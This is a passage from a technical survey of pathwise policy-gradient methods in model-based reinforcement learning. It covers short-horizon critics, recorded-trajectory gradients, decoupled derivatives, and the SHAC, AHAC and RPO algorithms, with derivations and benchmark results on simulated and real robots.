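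*Total stochastic gradient algorithms and applications in reinforcement learning* (Parmas, 2019) separated the two effects with an estimator called the Gaussian shaping gradient. At each step, the estimator fits a Gaussian to the particles, computes how the expected cost under that Gaussian depends on its mean and covariance, and assigns each particle a cost according to its contribution to those two quantities. This shapes the objective roughly as in PILCO, but the particles still follow their own trajectories and total propagation still computes the gradient.

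On the tip cost at k = 1, shaping raised the success rate of total propagation from 48 to 69 per cent, close to PILCO's 73. At k = 0.01, the rate with shaping was 60 per cent, or 80 with 25 times the model noise variance, still short of PILCO's 92. On the angle cost, where there is only one correct route, shaping lowered the rate at k = 1 from 99 to 90 per cent. Both effects therefore contribute to PILCO's success, and whether shaping helps depends on the task. Deisenroth and Rasmussen had already argued that reward shaping could not fully explain this success, since PILCO could solve the swing-up even when the cost rewarded only states within about a thousandth of a millimetre of the target.

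Shaping also caused some runs of both PILCO and the shaping gradient to settle on a poor policy. This policy exploited the tail of the fitted Gaussian, which lowered the predicted cost even though no real trajectory followed it.

### From a few hundred parameters to image-based agents

Researchers continued to use pathwise gradients through Gaussian-process particles after *PIPPS* criticised the approach. *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) introduces MC-PILCO, which simulates particles, averages their cost and backpropagates without a likelihood ratio. This method removes PILCO's restrictions on the model and the policy. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) builds on MC-PILCO and reports that its drawback is the heavy computation the particles require.

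Total propagation was harder to scale up. Choosing its weights requires every particle's gradient with respect to every policy parameter, at every step. With 300 particles, that is 76,200 numbers per estimator for the cart-pole policy, which has 254 parameters, and would be 300 million for a neural network with a million parameters.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Scalable Composite Policy Gradient Estimators* (Parmas, Seno and Aoki, 2023) removed this obstacle with Total Propagation X, which compares and combines the two estimates at the actions, then backpropagates the combined gradient through the policy network once. An action usually has only a few coordinates, so computing the variances takes little compute, and each coordinate gets its own weight instead of one shared across the whole policy. However, the variance at the actions is only an indirect measure of the variance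 of the final policy gradient, which the original algorithm measured directly. IVW-H, from *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), also combines the estimates at the actions, with a separate weight for each step and action dimension.

Parmas, Seno and Aoki tested Total Propagation X in Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model from images and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. Dreamer failed when the rollouts were long, but adding Total Propagation X made it learn reliably with little extra computation.

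## Stochastic value gradients: short model rollouts and real trajectories

Total propagation keeps the full rollout and gives little weight to derivatives that have crossed many steps. A simpler option is to shorten the product of Jacobians by stopping the rollout after a few steps and using a critic to estimate the rest of the return. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, developed this idea and a second one, which takes the states from recorded trajectories and uses the learned model only for its derivatives. This second method does not shorten the product, but it evaluates every Jacobian at a state that the system actually reached.

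### A critic at the end of a short rollout

Tasks without a fixed end usually discount the future. A reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, often 0.99. One can cut the discounted return after H steps and replace the remainder with a critic Q̂(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

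J_H(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ Q̂(s_H, a_H) ],  with t running from 0 to H − 1

The effect of the first action on the state s_H now passes through only H − 1 closed-loop Jacobians. The critic stays fixed while the policy changes, so the gradient includes only the actions within the rollout. Later actions contribute when another rollout starts from a later state.

Heess and colleagues call their methods stochastic value gradients, or SVG, and put the number of model steps in brackets. SVG(0) needs no model, and its gradient is (∂Q̂/∂a)(∂π/∂θ). SVG(1) takes one step and uses a critic V̂(s) that depends on the state alone:

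(∂r/∂a + γ (∂V̂/∂s′)(∂f/∂a)) ∂π/∂θ

This contains the derivative of the next state with respect to the action, but no product over time. SVG(∞) has no critic and backpropagates through the whole episode. Heess and colleagues left the rollout lengths in between for others to try. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) describes a version that unrolls a learned model for N steps and ends with a critic of states and actions, as in the form written above.

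A critic also reduces gradient noise because it estimates an average. Backpropagation along a single rollout gives the slope of one outcome, while the critic fits the returns of many recorded trajectories. In the logistic map, where noise makes the average outcome nearly flat, a well-fitted critic would have a slope close to zero at points where a sampled derivative is on the order of 10¹⁵. However, the critic introduces its own error, since the policy gradient uses the critic's slopes and ordinary training fits only its values.

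### Choosing the horizon

Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, derived a bound on the gradient error that shows how H trades one source of error against another. Let ε_f be the largest error in the model's derivatives along the rollout, and ε_Q the error in the critic's derivative at its end. K limits how fast the state's sensitivity to θ grows per step, L limits how far one step of dynamics and policy can stretch a difference, and L_r and L_Q are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the critic. Their derivation gives

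error ≤ ε_f [ L_r Σ (γK)ᵗ (Lᵗ⁺¹ − 1)/(L − 1) + L_Q (γK)ᴴ (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1) ] + ε_Q (γK)ᴴ

with the sum again from 0 to H − 1. The part multiplied by ε_f grows with H, and in an unstable system it grows exponentially. The last term belongs to the critic. The usual argument for a longer rollout is that it pushes the critic further into the future, where discounting shrinks its error. According to the bound, that holds only if γK is below 1. The proof takes K to be larger than 1, so with γ = 0.99 it leaves a narrow range, up to about 1.01.

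Suppose the critic's slope is off by 1 in both linear systems from the first section. With H = 1, this shifts the gradient for the first action by 0.99 in each system. With H = 10, the shift is 0.35 in the system with feedback, where each Jacobian is 0.9, and 4.7 in the system without feedback, where each Jacobian is 1.2. The gradient itself also tends to grow in the unstable system, so the relative error may not get worse, but discounting no longer suppresses the critic's error.

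The bound describes a worst case. Clavera and colleagues define ε_f by comparing the model's derivative at the predicted state with the true derivative at the true state, so ε_f includes the drift of the rollout and can itself increase with H.

These errors are unknown in practice, so Clavera and colleagues could not use the bound to choose the horizon H and tuned it like any other setting. They tested the predicted trade-off on a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, because its exact gradient has a formula. As H increased, the gradient error first fell, because the model's derivatives were more accurate than the critic's, and then rose as the model's errors accumulated. The gradient error was lower when they used the true dynamics instead of the learned model.

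Their algorithm, MAAC, uses several probabilistic networks as its model and averages the gradient over several imagined rollouts from each starting state. They tested it on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo against four other methods:

- soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses no model
- MBPO, which trains SAC partly on imagined data
- STEVE, which uses a model to improve the critic's training targets
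- SVG(1)

MAAC learned faster than all of them. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane, it came close to the best achievable return in just over 50 episodes, while the earlier model-based methods needed at least twice as many. On the four-legged ant, it needed about 150. Setting H to 0 hurt performance more than removing any other component tested in the main comparison. One rollout per starting state was enough for the simple robots but not for the ant. But each iteration took longer to run, at 1,312 seconds on the half-cheetah compared with 708 for MBPO.

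Amos, Stanton and colleagues (2020) varied the horizon H in *On the model-based stochastic value gradient for continuous reinforcement learning*. They observed that SAC's policy update is already SVG(0) with a bonus for randomness in the policy, so one can start from SAC and raise H. Their model is a single deterministic recurrent network, and their critic learns only from real data. The table gives the average return over ten trials, after 50,000 training steps for the swimmer and the PETS cheetah and 200,000 for the others. The PETS cheetah, a variant of the same runner, comes from an earlier planning study.

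| Task | H = 0 (SAC) | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 5 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 511 | 3,691 | 4,473 | 3,833 | 2,897 | 3,222 | 1,389 |
| Hopper | 2,180 | 1,594 | 2,852 | 2,024 | 2,062 | 609 | −2,511 |
| Swimmer | 351 | 348 | 350 | 341 | 348 | 341 | 303 |
| Cheetah | 6,515 | 6,890 | 8,752 | 9,220 | 8,175 | 6,129 | 2,477 |
| Walker | 1,265 | −292 | 448 | 878 | 1,852 | 1,309 | −2,328 |
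| PETS cheetah | 3,260 | 5,321 | 5,800 | 5,637 | 5,808 | 4,896 | 4,248 |

The best horizons are 2, 3 and 4, except on the swimmer, where the horizon hardly matters up to 5. Returns often varied by more than 1,000 between trials, so neighbouring columns may not differ, but the decline at H = 10 on the hopper, the cheetah and the walker is too large to be chance. Ten steps is very short compared with the 30 that cart-pole policies trained through. The table doesn't show why the method fails at H = 10, since prediction errors, derivative errors and sampling noise all increase with H.

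At its best horizon, the method beat POPLIN on every task except the PETS cheetah, where POPLIN scored 12,228. POPLIN evaluates thousands of imagined rollouts for each action and had access to the true reward function, whereas Amos and colleagues learned theirs. On the tasks from the MBPO study, they fixed the horizon H at 2, matched the best competing results and trained a simulated humanoid to run.

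They got these results with a model that generalised worse than the ensembles in competing methods. Two-step rollouts that begin at recorded states stay close to the training data, so the model may not need to generalise far. When the same kind of model was used to train the critic, learning went well at first but then deteriorated on the harder tasks, probably because the model's error grew as the replay buffer filled up. Clavera and colleagues had found imagined data important for MAAC, which also trained its critic on them. MAAC's larger ensemble may account for the difference, but neither study tested that.

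Short windows have not eliminated gradient instability. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, report unstable gradient norms when they backpropagate through step-by-step model rollouts.

### Making the model reproduce a recorded trajectory

A rollout inside a learned model drifts from what the real system would do. If each prediction is off by at most ε and one step can stretch a difference by up to a factor of L, Song and colleagues bound the error after k steps by ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). For L = 1.2 and k = 50, a one-step error of 0.001 can grow to about 45. The derivatives are then evaluated at states the real system would never visit.

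SVG(∞) avoids this by running the policy on the real system first. The difficulty is that the pathwise gradient needs the noise behind each step, and a recorded trajectory contains only states and actions. Suppose the policy is a = μ(s; θ) + σε, where ε now stands for random noise, and the model is s′ = f̂(s, a) + ξ, where ξ is noise in the environment. For a recorded step from s to s′, both equations can be solved for the noise:

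ε = (a − μ(s; θ))/σ,  ξ = s′ − f̂(s, a)

With these values, the model and the policy reproduce the recorded step exactly, and repeating this for every step reproduces the whole episode. With the noise held fixed, the backward recursion runs as it would in an imagined rollout, except that it evaluates every derivative at a recorded state and action.

Heess and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule. A simulation draws the noise first and computes the outcome from it. Drawing the outcome first, and then the noise from its distribution given that outcome, gives the same joint distribution, so the real system can supply the outcome. This also covers models in which noise enters in a more complicated way and several noise values could explain the same step, since one can sample from that conditional distribution.

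The two orders agree exactly only if the model is correct. Otherwise, ξ also contains the model's prediction error, and holding ξ fixed treats that error as constant when the state changes slightly. This ignores the rate at which the error changes with the state, which is the error in the model's Jacobian, so recorded states cannot correct wrong derivatives.

Using recorded states also does not stop correct derivatives from growing. For the logistic map s′ = 4s(1 − s) used earlier, suppose the model has learned 3.99 instead of 4. An imagined rollout diverges from the real one within about ten steps, and its derivatives are then unrelated to the true ones. At the recorded states, however, each of the model's derivatives is 0.9975 times the true value. Over 50 steps, their product has the correct sign and is 0.88 times the true product, but it is still of the order of 10¹⁵.

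When the dynamics are gentler, recorded states can make very long rollouts usable. In one of Heess and colleagues' tests, the policy moves a hand in a plane and pulls a ball along by a spring, while gravity and random forces act on the ball. The hand and ball must reach one of two target arrangements after 10 seconds, with a reward only at the last of 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily. An otherwise identical algorithm that backpropagated along imagined trajectories made little progress, and a likelihood-ratio method did very poorly. Backpropagating through 1,000 steps probably worked because each step lasted only a hundredth of a second and the spring pulls the ball back when it moves away.

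In a second test, on steering a three-link swimmer towards a goal, Heess and colleagues shrank the model from 20 hidden units per state variable to 10 and then 5. SVG(∞) deteriorated sharply, but SVG(1) still worked with 5 units per variable. Both used recorded states, so the likely cause is the model's derivatives, which SVG(∞) multiplies over the whole episode and SVG(1) uses only once. Gradient clipping was also needed mainly for SVG(∞).

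Recorded trajectories reflect the policy that produced them, which makes them harder to reuse once the policy has changed. SVG(∞) updates the policy once per episode and never uses that episode's data to update it again. To reuse old data, Heess and colleagues stored past steps for SVG(1) and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose the recorded action than the policy that took it. This variant did best overall in their experiments. The weights can become very large, so they capped them at 5 in most tasks. Clavera and colleagues object that these weights increase the variance of the gradient, and therefore take their states from the model.

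### Feedback inside the policy

Westenbroek and colleagues also compute their gradients along real trajectories, but they build a stabilising feedback controller into the policy. They take the derivatives from the same rough physical model they used to design the controller. In the unstable linear system s′ = 1.2s + a, for example, the learned part of the policy would choose a target s̄ instead of the action, and a fixed controller would set the action to a = 0.3(s̄ − s). Each closed-loop Jacobian is then 0.9, whatever targets the policy learns.

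They prove what this gains in general. Suppose that the product of any j successive Jacobians is at most a constant times αʲ, for the robot and for the model, and that the model's derivatives are off by at most Δ. For a horizon H and N rollouts, the bias and variance of the gradient and the curvature of the objective have the following bounds, leaving out constant factors:

| Growth per step | Bias | Variance | Curvature |
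|---|---|---|---|
| α > 1 | H²αᴴΔ | H⁴α²ᴴ/N | H⁴α³ᴴ |
| α = 1 | H²Δ | H⁴/N | H⁴ |
| α < 1 | HΔ | H²/N | H |

For α = 1.05 and H = 100, the exponential factors are about 130 for the bias, 17,000 for the variance and 2.3 million for the curvature. They disappear when α is below 1. These are upper limits. The last row applies only if a controller designed for the simplified model also stabilises the real robot.

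The first robot was a one-tenth-scale car, with a model that tracked its position, speed and heading. The model left out drag and motor delays, and wrongly assumed that the car drove straight when its wheels pointed straight. The car had to follow a figure of eight made of two circles 3 metres across, at 5.5 seconds a lap. The feedback controller alone followed the track poorly. After eight rounds of training on 16.5 seconds of driving each, 2.2 minutes in total, the car followed it much more closely.

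They repeated the test on a Go1, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. The model had only three variables, two for position on the ground and one for heading, because the robot's own software controlled the legs. Tracking improved after 5.9 minutes of data.

In a detailed simulation of the car, the method learned faster than MBPO, SVG, SAC and PPO, a widely used likelihood-ratio method. All of them acted through the same feedback controller, so the comparison shows the value of knowing some physics in advance but does not isolate the value of feedback. Tracking also suits the approach because the reward at each moment depends mostly on recent targets, so little is lost if feedback removes the influence of earlier ones. Westenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear how to design a suitable controller for tasks with a lot of contact, such as handling objects.

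### Simulated states and learned derivatives

Many fast robot simulators provide accurate trajectories but no derivatives. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2025), in *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation*, therefore let the simulator generate the states and a neural network supply the derivatives. They call the method DMO, for decoupled forward-backward model-based policy optimisation. Each step works as follows:

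1. The simulator computes the next state s′ from the current state and action.
2. The network computes its own prediction ŝ′ from the same inputs.
3. The rollout continues from s′.
4. On the way back, the program hands the gradient that arrives at s′ to ŝ′, from where it passes through the network to the previous state and action.

The rollout uses ŝ′ + (s′ − ŝ′), where ŝ′ is the network's prediction and s′ is the simulator's next state, and treats the bracketed term as a constant. This has the same effect as inferring additive noise in SVG(∞). The network only has to be accurate for one step at a time, because each step starts from the simulator's state.

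DMO also uses short rollouts. It backpropagates through 16 steps, and most versions add a critic trained on simulated states. The main version follows SHAC, a short-window method for differentiable simulators.

The eight tasks covered an ant, a hopper, a cheetah, two humanoids, a robotic hand and two behaviours of the four-legged Go2 robot, walking and balancing on its front legs. DMO trained on 4 million simulated steps per task, or 8 million for balancing. Its average score was higher than PPO's after 160 million steps and SAC's after 40 million, and it took up to 20 per cent less time. It also beat an updated version of MAAC with the same 4 million steps. Where the simulator had derivatives, DMO performed about as well as the methods that used them. Both Go2 policies worked on the real robot.

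The most direct test of decoupling changed only the source of the states. When the network generated the trajectories as well as the derivatives, the average final score fell to little more than half. In the five tasks with a differentiable simulator, Amigo and colleagues compared both gradients with the simulator's own, and the decoupled gradient was closer in direction. This is stronger evidence than the hand task because it covers several robots, but the windows were 16 steps long, so it doesn't show how the method would behave over hundreds of steps.

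Walking could be learned without the critic, because the reward scored each movement in such detail that 16 steps were enough to tell good behaviour from bad. Without the critic, training used the fewest samples with a batch size of 1, which suggests that the gradients in this task were not very noisy. The method requires a differentiable reward. A fixed bonus for every step without a fall, for example, has a gradient of zero, so the policy can learn from it only through the critic.

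### Replacing the simulator with a large world model

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulator with a second learned model for tasks that are hard to simulate. A large diffusion model, trained on video and actions from a real robot, generates the images of each rollout. A small recurrent model encodes each image into a compact state and supplies the derivatives in that state space. The two models can therefore use different variables to describe the world, which the original DMO did not allow.

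One reason for the split is the memory and time needed to backpropagate through the large model. For a humanoid task, backpropagating through 16 steps took 45.6 gigabytes of memory and 1.5 seconds for a single starting state. The 128 parallel rollouts in training would have required 128 high-end processors. The same computation with the small model took 59 milliseconds and 3.6 gigabytes.

They trained policies entirely inside the learned models and then tried each one ten times on a real robot. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position with a robot arm, pushing a cube into a goal with a Go2, and grasping and lifting a box with a G1 humanoid. The large models for these tasks had learned from 4, 12 and 20.9 hours of data, respectively. PPO trained inside the same large models, and the imitation policy learned from human demonstrations.

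| Task | Decoupled gradients | PPO | Imitation | Small model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T-shaped block | 9/10 | 1/10 | not tested | 0/10 |
| Push the cube into the goal | 9/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 | 0/10 |
| Grasp and lift the box | 8/10 | 1/10 | 7/10 | 0/10 |

The imitation score for the cube counts runs that brought the cube close to the goal, since none put it fully in. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 8 successes from 7, but the small model clearly failed on its own in all three tasks. It could provide useful derivatives at states from the large model, but its own rollouts were too inaccurate to train on.

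The derivatives did not have to be especially accurate either. For the humanoid, Amigo and colleagues compared each gradient's direction with that of the gradient obtained by differentiating the large model, leaving out the critic's part. The cosine similarity was 0.52 for the decoupled gradient and 0.35 when the small model also generated the states. Before the small model had trained on rollouts from the current policy, the similarity was 0.08. A cosine of 0.52 still means an angle of almost 60 degrees, and the reference gradient comes from a learned model that may be wrong.

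Giving up the simulator also lets policies exploit errors in the model again. Early in training, the humanoid policy learned to make the box jump into its hand, or to pull it closer without touching it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the large model on the results. They needed seven rounds and 4.4 hours of additional data.

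## The simulated Ant robot: long backpropagation and short windows

In most of the experiments so far, the derivatives came from a learned or simplified model, so errors in that model could explain a failure. A differentiable simulator rules out this explanation because its equations define the task, and automatic differentiation is applied to those same equations. If training still fails, the cause must lie in the dynamics, the policy or the optimiser.

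A common test is the Ant, a simulated robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. The policy sets the torque at each joint, and the reward depends mainly on forward speed. The Ant can only move by pushing its feet against the ground, and each footfall changes its velocities abruptly.

### How the objective roughens with rollout length

Metz and colleagues used the Ant from Brax, a differentiable physics engine, with Brax's default policy network and random actions. They worked in double precision, so rounding is unlikely to have caused what they saw.

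They first fixed the random numbers, moved the policy's weights along one random direction and plotted the loss for rollouts of different lengths. The curve was smooth for short rollouts but became more jagged as they grew longer, until tiny changes in the weights changed the loss a great deal. They then averaged the loss over many draws of the policy's noise for rollouts of eight steps, and the average was far smoother than the individual curves. They also measured how much the pathwise gradient varied between draws at several points along the same line. The variance grew exponentially with the length of the rollout, at a rate that depended strongly on the point. Parmas and colleagues had found the same pattern on the cart-pole, but with a learned model.

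To trace the cause, Metz and colleagues compared an ordinary randomly initialised policy with a copy whose weights they had multiplied by 0.01, a factor they chose so that the gradient would not explode. They computed the eigenvalues of the closed-loop Jacobian at each step and of the product of all Jacobians up to that step. The product is the more reliable guide, for the reason given in the first section.

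With the ordinary initialisation, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 in absolute value. The largest eigenvalue of the product grew exponentially, and the gradient norm grew with it. With the scaled initialisation, many eigenvalues were close to 1, the product hardly grew, and the gradient did not explode.

Both policies ran in the same simulator, so the difference came from the policy alone. Scaling the weights makes the network almost insensitive to its input, which nearly removes the term (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s) from the closed-loop Jacobian. It also moves the average torques close to zero, which changes how the Ant moves and hits the ground. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

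The small initialisation is also a limited remedy. A policy with almost no output does not walk, so training has to increase the weights again. Metz and colleagues note that such stable regions are often uninteresting and that optimisation tends to move towards instability.

### Backpropagating through 400 steps

Metz and colleagues then tried to train a walking policy by backpropagating the reward through 400 steps. They searched extensively over the training settings but found none that produced a useful policy.

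Truncated backpropagation is the usual remedy. The rollout still runs for all 400 steps, but every K steps the program treats the current state as a constant. This resets dsₜ/dθ to zero in the recursion from the first section, so every product has fewer than K Jacobians. The gradient leaves out any effect an action has on rewards after its window ends.

This omission biases the gradient, and more samples do not remove the bias. Suppose a position s starts at zero and follows s′ = s + a, each step earns a reward of s − ½a², and the policy plays the same action a at all 400 steps. The full gradient is zero at the best action, 199.5. With windows of 10 steps, the truncated gradient includes an action's effect on at most nine later rewards instead of up to 399, so gradient ascent would settle on an action of 4.5, about 1/44 of the best one.

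With short windows, the Ant also learned a short-sighted policy, lunging a short distance and staying on its feet. Long windows failed every time. The Ant learned to walk only with window lengths in a narrow range between these extremes, probably because a very short window ends before a stride produces its reward, while a long one makes the gradient variance explode again.

Metz and colleagues also describe a softer version of truncation that multiplies the backward signal by a factor below 1 at every step. This discounts distant effects instead of dropping them, which still biases the gradient.

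Clipping the average gradient over a batch to a fixed length instead keeps its direction the same, and with exploding gradients that direction is mostly noise. If the noise in the average is 1,000 times as long as the true gradient, a clipped step has only about a thousandth of its length along the true gradient, whatever the threshold.

Clipping each rollout's gradient separately reduces the noise, but the bias noted in the first section can be severe. Suppose 99 rollouts have a gradient of 1 and one has a gradient of −200. The average is −1.01. Clipping every gradient to a length of at most 10 changes the average to 0.89, which has the opposite sign. This happens when the rare large gradients carry real information, which is usually impossible to know in advance.

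On the Ant, Metz and colleagues varied the learning rate and the clipping threshold together and found no combination that gave a positive result. PPO, which needs no derivatives of the simulator, easily outperformed all their gradient-based runs, including the ones that learned to walk. The task was therefore learnable, and the failure came from the gradients.

Least-squares shadowing avoids the explosion by computing a different derivative. Ordinary differentiation keeps the starting state fixed, and in a chaotic system a small change in a parameter then leads to a very different trajectory. *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (Wang, Hu and Blonigan, 2012) lets the starting state change as well. The method finds a trajectory of the altered system that stays close to the original throughout, by solving a least-squares problem over all time steps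 at once. The difference between the two trajectories stays small, so it gives a usable derivative. This is the derivative of a long-run average in an ergodic system, where nearly every start leads to the same average. The method cannot give the derivative of the return from a particular start, because the new trajectory starts from a different state. Wang, Hu and Blonigan tested it on two standard oscillating systems, one of them chaotic, and a simple aeroelastic model. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (Ni and Wang, 2016) presents a later version that restricts the computation to the directions in which trajectories separate. The Ant does not fit these assumptions well, because its episodes are short, begin near a standing position and often end with a fall.

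### SHAC: a critic at the end of every window

A critic can supply the gradient from later rewards that truncation leaves out. In the example with windows of 10 steps, the best action is again 199.5 if the critic's slope at the end of each window equals the number of rewards still to come. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in the short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC). Its objective is the critic-closed return of the previous section, with an exact simulator in place of the learned model.

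They wrote a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on a graphics processor and models contact with damped springs, which makes the forces smoother. They first used it to vary a single weight in a trained humanoid policy and record the objective over a rollout of 1,000 steps. The curve was jagged and had jumps, partly because an episode ends when the humanoid falls. The gradient from backpropagation had a norm above 10⁶.

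With a 32-step window and a critic, the curve for the same weight was smooth, and the computed gradient closely matched its slope. Some of this smoothness is guaranteed because the critic is itself a smooth network. The critic's estimates could still be wrong, so the training results are the more important test.

In each iteration of SHAC, 64 copies of the robot run for 32 steps. The algorithm backpropagates through these windows, updates the policy once and retrains the critic on the states just visited. The next windows start where the last ones ended, so the policy runs through whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but gradients never span more than 32 steps. A full training run on the Ant has 2,000 iterations, or about 4.1 million simulated steps.

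Xu and colleagues tested SHAC on six tasks: the cart-pole swing-up, the half-cheetah, the hopper, the Ant, a humanoid, and the lower body of a humanoid driven by 152 simulated muscles. SHAC learned better policies than PPO and SAC did, and from fewer simulated steps. Its advantage in computing time was smaller, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the simulation, and on the cart-pole PPO and SAC were competitive. On the muscle-driven humanoid, SHAC matched PPO's reward after about 35 minutes, more than 17 times faster than PPO, and after an hour and a half it had twice the reward of the best policy from PPO or SAC. The Ant reached a reward of 5,000 in 13 minutes with SHAC and in 27 hours with REDQ, a model-free method known for learning from little data.

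Without a critic, backpropagation did badly on every task that involved contact. Xu and colleagues used 64-step windows on the cart-pole, which the method solved, and 128-step windows on the other tasks. The Ant ended up leaning forward without moving, much like the lunging policies of Metz and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also removed the critic from SHAC while keeping the 32-step window, and this version learned no reasonable policy on any of the four tasks they tried.

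That result seems to conflict with the narrow range of window lengths in which Metz and colleagues' Ant learned to walk without a critic. The two studies used different simulators, rewards and optimisers, and a fixed window of 32 steps may have fallen outside that range. Either way, the critic makes training less sensitive to the choice of window length.

Window length still matters. Xu and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps on the Ant, and the best policies came from 16 and 32. They attribute the decline at long windows to a rougher objective. But they kept the number of simulated steps per update constant, so the 4-step version averaged over 512 rollouts and the 128-step version over only 16. Having fewer rollouts may explain part of the decline.

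A later experiment suggests that much of the gradient inside these windows is unnecessary. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (You, Liu and Abraham, 2025) changed one line of SHAC's code so that the backward pass treats the policy's input as a constant. This removes the policy's reaction from the closed-loop Jacobian and leaves only ∂f/∂s. With all other settings unchanged, performance was comparable to the original's over five random seeds. The omission could do harm over long rollouts. In the linear system with feedback from the first section, it would turn each factor of 0.9 back into 1.2. Over 32 steps, with a critic at the end, the difference evidently matters much less.

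### AHAC: fitting the window to the contacts

SHAC uses the same window everywhere, whether the robot is in the air or hitting the ground. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, trace much of its remaining gradient error to stiff contact, where the derivatives of the simulator become very large. They compare the pathwise gradient with the likelihood-ratio gradient, both averaged over a finite number of samples, and derive the bound

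difference ≤ H B_r B_π (½ + B_f^(H−1))

where B_r, B_π and B_f are the largest derivatives of the reward, the policy and the simulator. The bound grows with the horizon and also with the stiffness of the contact, through B_f.

The bound is far too loose to serve as a numerical estimate. If a 32-step window contains one impact with a derivative of 500 and every other factor is about 1, the product of Jacobians is about 500, but the bound is 500 to the 31st power, on the order of 10⁸³. The bound does explain why Georgiev and colleagues look for individual stiff steps. In a small test, they fired a ball at a wall and compared the two gradients at each of 40 steps, using 1,024 samples of each. The difference stayed low until the ball hit the wall, then grew. The next section explains why a pathwise gradient can be biased at a contact as well as noisy.

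The paper's first algorithm, AHAC-1, simulates one robot and ends the window as soon as the norm of the simulator's derivative exceeds 500. The gradient then omits the derivative through the impact, and the critic has to estimate the impact's effect on later rewards. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, AHAC-1 reached a higher reward than SHAC did with 32-step windows.

This does not carry over directly to many robots in parallel, because each one hits the ground at a different moment and common software cannot easily cut each rollout separately. Georgiev and colleagues also tried cutting the gradient at stiff contacts inside SHAC's fixed windows, but this did not help, probably because gradients from pieces of different lengths vary too much.

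They therefore looked for one window length that all the robots could share. When they varied SHAC's window on the Ant, the reward was highest, and varied least between runs, at about 28 steps, which is roughly the period of the Ant's gait. The full algorithm, AHAC, finds such a length during training. It maximises the usual return under the constraint that the contact derivatives stay below a threshold at every step. Each step of the window has a multiplier that penalises violations, and AHAC uses these multipliers to adjust the shared window length, which settled at 29 steps on the Ant. AHAC also trains two critics instead of one, and keeps training them until their error stops falling.

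Georgiev and colleagues tested AHAC on five running tasks, which used the hopper, the Ant, the four-legged ANYmal robot, a humanoid and the muscle-driven lower body, with ten runs each. They compared it with PPO, SAC, SHAC and Amos and colleagues' version of SVG, which they could not tune because a single run took up to two weeks. AHAC's final reward was 40 per cent higher than PPO's across all tasks and 41 per cent higher on the Ant. PPO and SAC still earned less reward than AHAC on the Ant after 3 billion training steps.

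Much of this advantage comes from features that SHAC already had. On the muscle-driven body, SHAC earned 44 per cent more reward than PPO and AHAC earned 64 per cent more, which puts AHAC about 14 per cent ahead of SHAC. Results also varied more between runs with SHAC and AHAC than with PPO, which Georgiev and colleagues read as a sign of remaining gradient noise.

They also added AHAC's changes to SHAC one at a time on the Ant. The adaptive horizon raised the reward most, and the second critic mainly reduced the differences between runs. Fixing SHAC's window at 29 steps from the start helped less than letting it adapt, apparently because the best window is different when the robot is still learning to stand and push off than when its gait is finished.

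### Using each backward pass more than once

SHAC uses each gradient for only one update, although backpropagating through a simulator takes a lot of computation. Training with SHAC can also be unstable. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports sudden drops in performance during training with SHAC and with SAPO, a related method that also rewards randomness in the policy. In a humanoid run with SAPO, the drops coincided with updates that greatly changed the policy's action probabilities.

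Their method, RPO, splits the gradient in two. Let qₜ be the derivative of the return with respect to the action at step t, including all its later effects within the window and the critic's estimate at the end. The policy gradient is then

Σ (∂aₜ/∂θ) qₜ

Computing qₜ requires a backward pass through the simulator, whereas ∂aₜ/∂θ involves only the policy network. RPO therefore computes every qₜ once, stores it and uses it for five updates.

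After the first update, the policy would no longer choose the recorded actions with the same noise. RPO therefore infers new noise values, as Heess and colleagues did for recorded trajectories. It also weights each term, as they did when they reused old data, by the ratio

ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ)/π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The stored qₜ describe what happens if the old policy takes all the later actions, so they become less accurate as the policy changes. RPO limits this change by dropping any action whose ratio is below 0.2 or above 2 and by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities. It also gives a bonus for randomness, as SAPO does.

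All the methods in the comparison used a horizon of 32 steps. GI-PPO makes one pathwise update and then switches to likelihood-ratio updates on the same data. The tasks were four of the running robots and a simulated hand that has to turn a cube to a target orientation. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score, from 12 random seeds on the hopper and two runs of each seed elsewhere.

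| Task | PPO | GI-PPO | SHAC | SAPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,146 ± 164 | 7,805 ± 1,159 | 8,206 ± 940 | 8,719 ± 947 | 8,891 ± 440 |
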